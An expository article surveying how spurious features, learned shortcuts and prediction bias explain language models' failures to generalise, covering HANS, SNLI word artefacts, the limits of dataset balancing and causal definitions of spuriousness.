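# Spurious features, shortcuts and prediction bias as explanations of why language models fail to generalise

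## The failure to be explained

Language models often score well on a test and then fail on other valid cases of the same task. The failures tend to follow a pattern in which the model gets one kind of sentence wrong nearly every time but handles a closely related kind correctly. Researchers in natural language processing explain this by spurious features in the training data, shortcuts the model has learned, or prediction bias, and often use the three terms interchangeably. Much of the evidence comes from models trained to classify pairs of sentences or answer questions about a passage, though researchers now look for the same failures in general-purpose chatbots.

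A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another might learn to answer yes whenever the first contains all the words of the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrated this rule with "The doctor was paid by the actor", which contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. They trained BERT, a Google language model that was among the strongest of its day, to make these judgements. It got 84% of the ordinary test right. It got 0% on passive sentences like the one about the doctor, which came from a purpose-built test set called HANS. On passives where the second sentence does follow, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", it got 100%.

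The training data makes these numbers less surprising. BERT learned this task from 392,702 sentence pairs. In 2,158 of them, the first sentence contains all the words of the second, and the second follows from it. In only 261, the first sentence contains them all but the second doesn't follow. A model that always applied the overlap rule would get those 261 wrong, about 0.07% of the set, and on a test with the same proportions the loss would be too small to notice. The 261 pairs are also fairly weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can learn a separate rule about negation and keep the one about overlap.

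The strict rule covers well under 1% of the training pairs, so it can't account for BERT's 84%. BERT merely loses no accuracy by following it. Overlap predicts the answer better when treated as a matter of degree. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a test of a rule based only on how many words two sentences share. The rule assigns one answer to pairs with high overlap, another to the middle range and a third to pairs with low overlap. Its weighted F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on a hard subset chosen to weaken such cues.

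McCoy and colleagues also tested a model that ignores word order. Such a model cannot distinguish "The doctor was paid by the actor" from "The actor was paid by the doctor", so it must give the same answer for both sentences about whether the doctor paid the actor, and one of those answers must be wrong. The model still scored 72% on the ordinary test.

### Inputs, labels and two tasks

Judging such pairs is called natural language inference, or NLI. The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label, or correct answer, is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. A feature is any property one can compute from the input, such as the presence of the word "not", the length of the hypothesis, or the share of its words that also occur in the premise. On a strict reading,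 the label for the doctor and the actor is neutral, because the doctor might have paid the actor too. But most readers would take the premise to suggest that he didn't, which points to contradiction. McCoy and colleagues avoided having to choose by merging neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment".

BERT's training pairs came from MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 pairs that Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone transcripts, government documents, travel guides and fiction. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one definitely incorrect. This produced the three labels in equal numbers but left the wording to the workers, who evidently seldom wrote a false or uncertain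 hypothesis by rearranging the words of the premise. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI dataset written by crowdworkers would have few such examples.

The other task that recurs in this literature is extractive question answering, in which the model is given a passage and a question and has to pick the answer out of the passage, word for word. The standard dataset is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage defines precipitation as "any product of the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". To find the answer by reading, one has to understand that "under" introduces a cause here, not a location.

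A model can also reach the right answer by simpler means. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) list habits that earlier researchers had found in question-answering models: a preference for answers close to the question's own words, for answers in the first two sentences, and for answers of only a few words. "Gravity" is one word long, appears in the first sentence, and comes two words after "falls", so a model that gets this question right may not have understood the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to make matching harder by asking the workers to avoid the passage's wording and by disabling copy and paste. Models still came to do so well on SQuAD that *Two Kinds of Recall* (2023) describes the benchmark as "solved" (the quotation marks are the paper's).

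### Fine-tuning and prompting

BERT's developers first trained it on a huge amount of text, largely by having it fill in hidden words. McCoy and colleagues then taught it NLI by fine-tuning it on MultiNLI, which means adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers fit the labels. The same procedure works for newer models. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) adds a classifier to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tunes it on MultiNLI, and uses HANS to look for the overlap rule.

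Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user describes the task in words, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model answers by continuing that text. Most people use chatbots this way.

A fine-tuned model has a definite set of task examples, so a researcher can count, as McCoy and colleagues did, how many support a bad rule and how many contradict it. That count is much harder to make for a prompted model, because the relevant training may be spread over a vast body of text and many other tasks. A model that wasn't fine-tuned for a particular test may also have seen the data before. Mikula and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on SQuAD with two that they used without further training, T0 and Flan-T5. T0's earlier training had left out SQuAD, but Flan-T5 had trained on more than 1,800 tasks, including SQuAD.

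BERT's 2019 scores no longer show what the best systems can do, but the failure is easy to reproduce in a model of that kind. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the words overlap and the hypothesis does not follow, though the second score varied widely between runs. McCoy and colleagues had found 16% on the same group of pairs.

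Newer models show failures that are at least related. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), Anthropic's Claude answered easy questions about complicated sentences without a reasoning step. It got 81% right when the sentence had a plausible meaning and 43% right when an equally complicated sentence had an implausible one. With reasoning switched on, most of that gap closed. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) links higher accuracy on sentence pairs that contain metaphors to greater word overlap and shorter sentences. This is a correlation, and short sentences with familiar wording may simply be easier.

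### What a test has in common with the training data

Researchers usually test a model by shuffling the data, training on one part and testing on the rest. This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the same process produced both parts, so any regularities in the training data will also appear in the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) points out that such a test cannot distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut if both fit those regularities. Distinguishing them requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source or procedure.

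It is harder to say how different the test data must be from the training data, because two out-of-distribution tests of the same model can give very different results. Williams and colleagues put only five of MultiNLI's ten kinds of text into the training set and kept the other five for testing. ESIM, a neural network that was near the top of the field at the time, scored 72.3% on new examples of the familiar kinds and 72.1% on the unfamiliar ones, which suggests almost no failure to generalise. The same trained network scored only 60.7% on SNLI, an older NLI dataset whose premises are image captions. That is 26 points below the 86.7% scored by a copy trained on SNLI itself.

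The same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses for MultiNLI's new kinds of text, under much the same instructions, so any habits in their writing would carry over into the test. Mikula and colleagues raise this as a general objection to out-of-distribution scores. Two datasets may share a misleading feature because people collected them in the same way, and a model that relies more heavily on that feature can then even score higher. A good score on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless one knows that the feature no longer predicts the right answer. The makers of a challenge set ensure this by choosing examples on which the suspected rule gives the wrong answer, as with the doctor and the actor.

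### Two meanings of "systematic"

Researchers often call these failures systematic, and the word has two meanings here that are easy to run together.

In one sense an error is systematic if it follows a pattern, so that someone who knows the relevant feature can predict where the model will go wrong. BERT's errors on HANS are systematic in this sense. Human errors on the same material are a useful contrast. McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 crowdworkers, who found it fairly hard and averaged 76%. But they got 75% right where the hypothesis followed and 77% where it didn't, so whatever caused their mistakes, it was not a readiness to say "entailment" whenever the words match. (Three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%.)

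The other sense concerns systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts by the rules that governed the old ones. Someone who knows the words "doctor", "actor" and "paid", and knows how the passive works, can understand any sentence made from them, including sentences nobody has ever uttered. A model fails in this sense if it handles familiar combinations but not new ones. Experimenters test for this by holding some combinations back from training. The model's errors on the new combinations may or may not follow a pattern.

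The running example could be a failure of either sort. BERT may predict "entailment" because the words match, or it may be unable to determine who paid whom. McCoy and colleagues favour the first explanation. They cite separate work in which BERT did well at subject-verb agreement, which requires at least some information about which noun is the subject. They infer that BERT had the grammatical information but that MultiNLI did little to train it to use that information. This evidence is indirect, since a model could get agreement right and still misinterpret a passive sentence. Most of the literature on shortcuts deals with errors that follow a pattern, and its results do not necessarily apply to the recombination of known parts.

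### Clever Hans

Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for the problem. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he discovered that the horse was responding to cues that its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, gave without knowing it. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans got 98% right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when he didn't. In a test with large blinders, Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and spotted the cues. The questioner leaned forward a little after asking the question, which started the tapping, and jerked his head slightly upward at the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst could now produce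 wrong answers at will. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

The cards and the blinders removed the cue, while the last experiment set the cue against the right answer, much as the passive sentence does with word overlap. An earlier, smaller pair of blinders was too weak a control for Pfungst. It often left it unclear whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans was right in 72% of those unclear cases. Von Osten counted such cases as unseen, which made it look as though the horse needed no visual signal. An out-of-distribution test that still contains the misleading feature can lead researchers to the same mistake.

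The three terms can each be given a place:

- A spurious feature is in the data: it predicts the label in the training set but not in all valid cases of the task, as word overlap does in MultiNLI.
- A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned, such as "if the words match, answer entailment", which works on data like the training data and fails elsewhere.
- Prediction bias is visible in a model's results, for instance as a gap in accuracy between questions whose answer lies close to the question's words in the passage and questions whose answer lies further off.

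## Spurious features defined by statistics

Identifying a spurious feature requires knowing something about the valid cases missing from the training data, and nobody has a list of those. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) offered a criterion that doesn't need such a list. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. If they are right, researchers can find spurious features by counting how often each word occurs with each label.

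Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. Formally, p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label y among inputs that have feature xᵢ, is uniform over the labels for every feature, so it is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three. Strict rules may still determine the label from the input, but applying them requires combining several features. They mostly treat individual words as the simple features, which they admit is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

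One of their examples is the word "amazing" in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a review is favourable. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are favourable. But a competent speaker knows that the word also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. A model that relies on the correlation has learned something about reviewers' habits but nothing about how words combine into a meaning. That's fine if its makers only want to sort reviews, but to find out whether the model understands them, they have to remove the correlation, because otherwise a program that just searches for "amazing" will score well.

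### How data collection creates the association

Real datasets depart from this ideal, and Gardner and colleagues give a simple model of how this happens. An annotator, meaning a person who writes or selects examples, draws them from an unbiased source in which half the examples containing "amazing" are positive. If a negative example contains "amazing", the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. The annotator keeps all other examples. The model is meant to approximate the resulting data, not to describe literally how people work.

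Take 200 draws that contain the word, 100 positive and 100 negative. The annotator keeps all 100 positive examples and, on average, 100(1 − r) of the negative ones. The replacements don't change the proportions, since they come from the same source and go through the same selection. The positive share among the examples with "amazing" is therefore

p(positive | "amazing") = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

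The share is 1/2 when r = 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. If the annotator rejects one in five of the unwanted examples (r = 0.2), 100 positive and 80 negative examples remain, and the share is 0.556.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Among n examples that contain the word, the observed share has mean p = 1/(2 − r) and variance p(1 − p)/n. As n grows, the variance shrinks towards zero but the mean doesn't change, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share.

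To test a real dataset for such a bias, one compares the observed share p̂ with the share p₀ that an unbiased dataset would have:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The z-score gives the gap in standard errors, the typical size of a chance deviation. It grows with the number of examples even if the annotator's habit stays the same. Suppose that r = 0.2 and the observed share is exactly 0.556. With 100 examples, the standard error is 0.05 and z is about 1.1, which could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.005 and z is about 11, which practically never arises by chance.

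Gardner and colleagues define an artefact as a statistically significant departure from the uniform share, so a dataset can acquire artefacts simply by growing. In SNLI, the NLI dataset built on image captions, they found far fewer artefacts in a random 24% of the training data than in the whole. A high z-score is therefore good evidence that an association exists, but the association may be very weak.

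Hiring more annotators helps only as far as their habits differ and cancel out. Habits they share, because they read the same instructions or speak the same language, remain in the data however many people contribute.

### The words of SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on every word in SNLI. The dataset has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. They used a significance level of 0.01, at which about 280 of the 28,000 words would look biased by chance. To prevent this, they divided the level by the number of words (the Bonferroni correction), which raises the threshold to a z-score of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then counts as an artefact if it appears with one label at least about 57% of the time, while for a word that occurs 10,000 times the threshold is about 36%.

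A very large number of words exceeded the threshold. "Nobody" is an extreme case. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 training pairs containing the word that were labelled contradiction and 13 with any other label, a z-score of about 68. This is probably because negating a caption is an easy way to contradict it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a premise about a boy in a large pool and the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool".

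Earlier researchers had found words like "nobody" with a measure called pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂(y | xᵢ)/p̂(y). When all labels are equally common, this ranks words by p̂(y | xᵢ) alone. A word that occurs once gets the highest possible rank, so researchers had to pick an arbitrary minimum frequency. The z-test takes frequency into account. It also identifies common words that are only slightly associated with a label, including some that few people would have suspected from reading the data. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

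Replacing the crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) examines NLI hypotheses written by GPT-4, Llama and Mistral for give-away words, meaning words that occur with one label at least 80% of the time. All three models produced them, and many came from the prompt. "There" indicated entailment in GPT-4's data, and "couch" indicated contradiction in Mistral's. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) suggests that the models copy features of the examples in their prompts. If so, the prompt affects a model much as the instructions affect a crowdworker.

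An association in the data can help explain a model's failure only if the model learns it. Gardner and colleagues tested whether ALBERT-base, a smaller relative of BERT, had learned such associations after fine-tuning on SNLI. From the words most associated with each label, they took the 50 with the highest z-scores and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label. The average was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. When they repeated the test for entailment with RoBERTa-base, another relative of BERT, fine-tuned on RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points, perhaps because RTE is about a hundredth the size of SNLI.

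So ALBERT had learned the associations, but single-word inputs are very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A model that sees only "nobody" and has to choose a label should choose contradiction, given how often the word appears with that label in SNLI. The result doesn't measure how much the word affects the model's prediction in a full sentence.

Serrano and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Competency Problems*, tested models on ordinary sentence pairs. For each label, they took roughly 50 words strongly associated with it and split the test examples containing those words into a group with that label and a group with other labels. A model that ignored the associations should have similar error rates on both groups. RoBERTa-large models fine-tuned on SNLI, and others fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions, were more accurate on the group with the usual label, and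 a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10¹⁶ tries. On a third dataset the evidence was mixed. These results are better evidence that models rely on the associations, but they are not conclusive, because examples with unusual labels may be harder or of lower quality for other reasons.

### Is "amazing" really no evidence of praise?

Someone who knows only that a review contains the word "amazing" should guess that it's favourable, and would usually be right. Gardner and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that the guess requires no understanding of how sentences work, so a test of that understanding shouldn't reward it. This seems to me a sound and uncontroversial principle for building tests. If "amazing" occurs equally often in favourable and unfavourable reviews, a high score has to come from something other than the presence of that word.

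It's much less clear that training data should meet this assumption. Gardner and colleagues say that such data is needed to evaluate systems "and (presumably) to train them". But a model trained on reviews that use "amazing" as often in complaint as in praise would learn a false picture of how people write. It would then do worse on ambiguous reviews, where the usual connotation of a word is the best evidence available.

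The assumption is most plausible for NLI, where the label describes a relation between two sentences and a single word ought to reveal little about it. Even there it has exceptions, such as "favorite", which is strongly associated with the neutral label in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues point out that this is to be expected, because SNLI's premises describe photographs, and a photograph rarely shows what someone's favourite thing is. The premise therefore usually neither establishes nor rules out a hypothesis about it. The association comes from the word's meaning and the source of the premises, so an annotator with no bad habits would still produce it.

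Gardner and colleagues make their own exception to the statistical test. They also applied the test to a parsing problem, deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to "ate", and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". The features are pairs of a verb and a preposition, and some pairs nearly always go with one answer. For example, "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic English, so after "have" a phrase starting with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun. Gardner and colleagues say in a footnote that such pairs are not artefacts. This is surely correct, but the pairs fail the statistical test, so exempting them requires knowledge of English.

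I think the main weakness of the statistical definition is that the z-test can't distinguish a crowdworker's habit from a fact about English. It shows only that a word and a label occur together more often than they would in a uniform dataset. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that words would very rarely be spread evenly across labels even if annotators were unbiased. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, object that even a perfect reader has to rely on some of the supposedly spurious words, such as "not".

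### The case against balancing

Dataset balancing tries to remove single-word correlations by adding or removing examples until the words no longer predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this can't succeed completely and that we shouldn't want it to.

They start by describing a cycle in which dataset makers filter out the examples that current models find easy, larger models solve what remains within a year or two, and the dataset makers then filter harder. Accuracy on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built by such filtering, rose from 47% to 93%. The score on DROP, a reading test, rose from 47 to 88.

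Part of the difficulty is that researchers mean different things by a spurious correlation. Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three definitions:

- An "ingenuine" correlation has no apparent reason behind it, like the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. The trouble is that people disagree about what counts as a reason. "Not" also goes with contradiction, and many would call that correlation genuine.
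- An "ungeneralizable" correlation works for particular examples but doesn't hold in general. It doesn't matter whether the correlation is genuine, but someone still has to decide how much harm to generalisation is enough.
- The "every-word" definition is the one from *Competency Problems*, on which any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

The every-word definition requires the least judgement, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that the reasoning behind it also applies to phrases. If "amazing" is spurious because context can reverse its meaning, then "very good" is spurious too, because putting "not" before it changes its meaning.

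They illustrate this with a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still get every training example right by memorising the pairs. It will call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it will have to guess at "good" on its own. The example is artificial because each pair is an entire input, but the same can happen with longer expressions, such as "worst day ever", in longer texts.

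Results on MultiNLI suggest that this happens in practice. By Serrano and colleagues' measure, the label shares of its words differ from one third by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5.7 in SNLI. MultiNLI is therefore close to balanced on single words, but BERT trained on it still failed on the passive sentences in HANS. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so counting individual words cannot detect it.

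Serrano and colleagues also tried balancing the data directly, by weighting the training examples so that thousands of words would each appear about equally often with every label. For SNLI they used 3,866 words, and the average deviation fell from 5.7 to 4.0 points. Models trained on the weighted data showed less bias, but the evidence of bias was still very strong for both SNLI and the duplicate questions. Two-word sequences had also become less balanced. In a sample of 200 from SNLI, their average deviation rose from 5.9 to 12.2 points. The models may have relearned the single-word associations through these pairs.

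Serrano and colleagues also suggest that reweighting may have failed because it doesn't add variety to the data. To balance "nobody" exactly, the 13 pairs without the contradiction label would have to carry two thirds of the word's total weight, but there would still be only 13 of them to learn from. If so, adding new examples might still work.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing pairs of words too, then triples, and so on, eventually destroys what the model is supposed to learn. They use the XOR function, in which two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the data is balanced for single features, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean showing each pair equally often with both labels, and then the pair would give no information about the label. If the added examples contain an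 extra symbol, the pattern survives as a rule about three features, but the next round of balancing removes that too. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves the model nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and keep enough signal. The XOR argument rules out making balancing complete by extending it to ever larger combinations of features. It doesn't undermine the original proposal, which requires balance only on simple features and leaves XOR perfectly learnable.

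### What balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that some of these correlations are useful. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill in the rest with defaults. The paper cites an estimate that a text states only 12% of the information it conveys. A model asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was should have answered Joe Biden by default, but Donald Trump if the conversation was about 2019, or Josiah Bartlet if it was about the first season of *The West Wing*. Common sense also relies on defaults. People are usually happy to get a present, though not always, and a model that had only seen balanced data about presents wouldn't know this.

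Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that defaults can mislead. Many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey because big commercial cities are often capitals. The answer about the president went out of date in January 2025. Schwartz and Stanovsky still think a model should do as people do and fall back on the most probable assumption when the context doesn't settle the question. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as associations between gender and occupation, where a default does harm.

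I find this argument persuasive for facts about the world but much less so for the word "nobody". There is no need for a model to assume that a sentence containing "nobody" contradicts the one before it. The argument is a reason not to remove every correlation, but there is still a good case for removing those that people have reason to think are accidents of data collection. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation.

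They recommend three things instead of more balancing, none of which they claim as new. The first is to give models richer contexts. A model trained on "amazing" only in praise should still interpret "not amazing" correctly, so they would add training text with plenty of negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, without removing the ordinary association between "amazing" and praise.

The second recommendation is to let models abstain or ask for clarification. Most classification tasks force a choice, so guessing from a weak cue carries no penalty. They tried the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. A RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on film reviews called it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating which words influenced the answer all put "great" or "surprise" in the top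 three. They present this single example only as an illustration. The recommendation is also in some tension with their defence of defaults, since a model would now need a criterion for when to guess and when to abstain. They call that an open research question.

Finally, they suggest fine-tuning less and putting the effort saved into larger test sets. A model that learns a task from a short description or a few dozen examples is not trained on the hundreds of thousands of crowdworkers' sentences in which "nobody" predicts contradiction. But the few examples may be biased too, and the model may have learned other biases from its original training text.

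Some benchmarks designed for large language models also contain word patterns that predict the right answers. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, trained simple classifiers on surface features of the questions in 19 benchmarks, chiefly single words and two-word sequences. On several benchmarks the classifiers predicted the right answers well above chance, though they could not do the reasoning that the questions were meant to test. Some language models did better on the questions that the classifiers got right, as one would expect if the models used the same patterns. Others did not, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive.

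## Spurious features defined by causes

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and the correlation arises by chance or from a third factor. The tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so the brightness predicts the tide fairly well, but changing the tide wouldn't change the brightness. Bell and Wang (2024) give this example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and note that such a correlation can be stable and useful. They reviewed 65 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts in machine learning and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or did harm.

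For language data, the causal question is whether the correct label would change if someone changed the word, which counting words can't settle.

### Changing a feature and leaving the rest alone

Suppose most restaurant reviews that mention pizza are favourable. Replacing "sushi" with "pizza" in a complaint still leaves a complaint. The replacement is an intervention, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while keeping everything else the same. Statisticians write p(Y | X = x) for the probability of label Y among examples that already have feature x, and p(Y | do(X = x)) for its probability after an intervention gives examples that feature. For pizza and praise, the first probability is high, and the second is no higher than the share of praise among all reviews.

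Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, used this idea to make sense of an informal test that engineers were already running. The engineers would change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that a model's estimate of the sentiment stayed the same. Let Z be the information that shouldn't matter, here the cuisine, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and nothing else had differed. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

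f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases with probability zero.

This definition is about the model's predictions, but Eisenstein applies the same idea to the correct label, which is invariant to a feature if changing the feature would never change the label. Even when the task makes the label invariant to a feature, a developer may fail to make the model invariant to it. A feature is spurious in the causal sense if it predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it.

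Veitch and colleagues describe two ways this can happen: a common cause and selection. As an example of a common cause, suppose book reviewers are more cheerful than clothes reviewers and also more likely to vote for each other's reviews. Reviews with a positive tone will then tend to have more "helpful" votes, even if the tone itself doesn't attract votes. As an example of selection, suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating in the dataset.

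### Pizza, sushi and "not"

Eisenstein built a toy grammar to compare the causal view with the statistical one in *Competency Problems*, on which a feature is spurious if it predicts the label at all. Every review in his example has three parts: a dish, a verb phrase and a description, as in "the pizza" + "turned out to be" + "crispy and delicious". By assumption, the dish has no effect on the sentiment, which depends only on the other two parts. The grammar first picks a dish and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

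| | Praise | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and controls how strongly dish and sentiment are correlated. Eisenstein does not fix its value, but if it is 0.6, a review praises pizza with probability 0.4 and complains about pizza with probability 0.1, so 0.4/0.5 = 80% of the pizza reviews are favourable. The dish is therefore informative about the label, but the label is invariant to the dish, because swapping the dish would not change the sentiment of any review.

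A model should ignore this correlation. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α might be −0.6, and only 20% of the pizza reviews would be favourable. A model that had learned to treat "pizza" as praise would do worse on these reviews than random guessing.

The grammar can also produce negations. A favourable review contains a phrase like "is delicious" with probability β₊ and one like "isn't disappointing" with probability 1 − β₊. An unfavourable review contains one like "is disappointing" with probability β₋ and one like "isn't delicious" with probability 1 − β₋. If β₊ and β₋ are both 1/2, all four combinations are equally common. Half of the reviews with "isn't" are then favourable, and so are half of those with "delicious", so neither word is informative about the label on its own. But the label is not invariant to these features, because changing "isn't" to "is" flips it, and so does changing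 "delicious" to "disappointing".

This perfect balance is very unlikely in real reviews, since people would have to negate half of what they say. Suppose they use a negation one time in ten, equally often in praise and in complaint (β₊ = β₋ = 0.9). "Isn't" is still independent of the label, but 90% of the reviews with a positive description are now favourable. This correlation can arise without any annotator bias, which is the basis of Eisenstein's objection to *Competency Problems*.

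So neither informativeness nor invariance implies the other. We can measure informativeness by counting, but to establish invariance we need a causal model of the task, and someone has to supply the domain knowledge for it. Eisenstein's central claim is that spuriousness and robustness can't be meaningfully defined without such knowledge. Partial knowledge may be enough. For example, we know that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to who the actors are, even if some actors appear mostly in good films.

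Eisenstein also argues that non-causal correlations are likely to be the fragile ones, because how often people say things varies a lot between settings, while the meanings of words are fairly stable. This seems right for the pizza example, but it doesn't make a causal feature safe to rely on alone. The 90% figure for positive descriptions depends on negation being rare, and it would fall to 50% among reviewers who negate half the time, even though "delicious" would still mean the same thing.

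Eisenstein himself raises a further difficulty. Researchers became interested in spurious correlations in language partly because "not" predicted contradiction in NLI data. Yet in the toy grammar neither criterion separates "not" from "delicious", because both words can be uninformative and changing either one changes the label. Calling "not" spurious and "delicious" legitimate therefore requires some other reason.

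### Necessary features and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues draw a finer distinction using two quantities from the literature on causation. Both depend on what the label would have been if a feature had been different. Y(X = x) denotes the label an example would have if someone set its feature X to x.

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if the feature did:

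PN(x, y) = p(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y).

The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that have neither. It is the probability that giving them the feature would produce the label:

PS(x, y) = p(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y).

Both are averages over the contexts in which the feature might appear. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature for a label as 1 − PS.

In the following invented example, the premise is always "A man is playing a guitar outside", the feature is the word "not" in the hypothesis, and the label of interest is contradiction.

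| Hypothesis | Label | Edited hypothesis | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is not outside | contradiction | The man is outside | entailment |
| The man is not playing an instrument | contradiction | The man is playing an instrument | entailment |
| The man is not making music | contradiction | The man is making music | entailment |
| The man is asleep and not dreaming | contradiction | The man is asleep and dreaming | contradiction |
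| The man is awake | entailment | The man is not awake | contradiction |
| The man is outdoors | entailment | The man is not outdoors | contradiction |
| The man is famous | neutral | The man is not famous | neutral |
| The man is tired | neutral | The man is not tired | neutral |
| The man is playing for money | neutral | The man is not playing for money | neutral |

The first four hypotheses contain "not" and are labelled contradiction. Deleting "not" changes the label in three of them, so PN = 3/4 = 0.75. The other five have neither the word nor the label, and adding "not" produces a contradiction in two, so PS = 2/5 = 0.4. The spuriousness of "not" is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

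Adding or deleting two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis would never change a label, so this feature's PN and PS are both 0 and its spuriousness is 1.

Joshi and colleagues estimated PN for real features on 20 randomly chosen examples. They used a language model to replace the relevant words with others that fitted the context, then labelled the results themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. The first two figures are rough because the sample is so small, but one would expect both to be higher than the figure for punctuation. The researchers did not estimate PS in this way, although their measure of spuriousness depends on it.

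### What an ideal model would do

A director's name is an irrelevant feature, with low PN and low PS. A favourable review stays favourable if "Spielberg" is replaced with another name, so an ideal model's prediction would not change either. If the name predicts praise in some dataset, this may be because the people who collected it found mostly good reviews of famous films.

A negation word can be necessary for a label without being sufficient, which gives it a high probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS). Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. If someone blanks out "not", even a careful human reader can't tell what the label should be. An ideal model would use the word together with the rest of the sentence, and would change its prediction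 whenever removing the word changed the correct label. A model goes wrong when it uses "not" and ignores the other words that matter.

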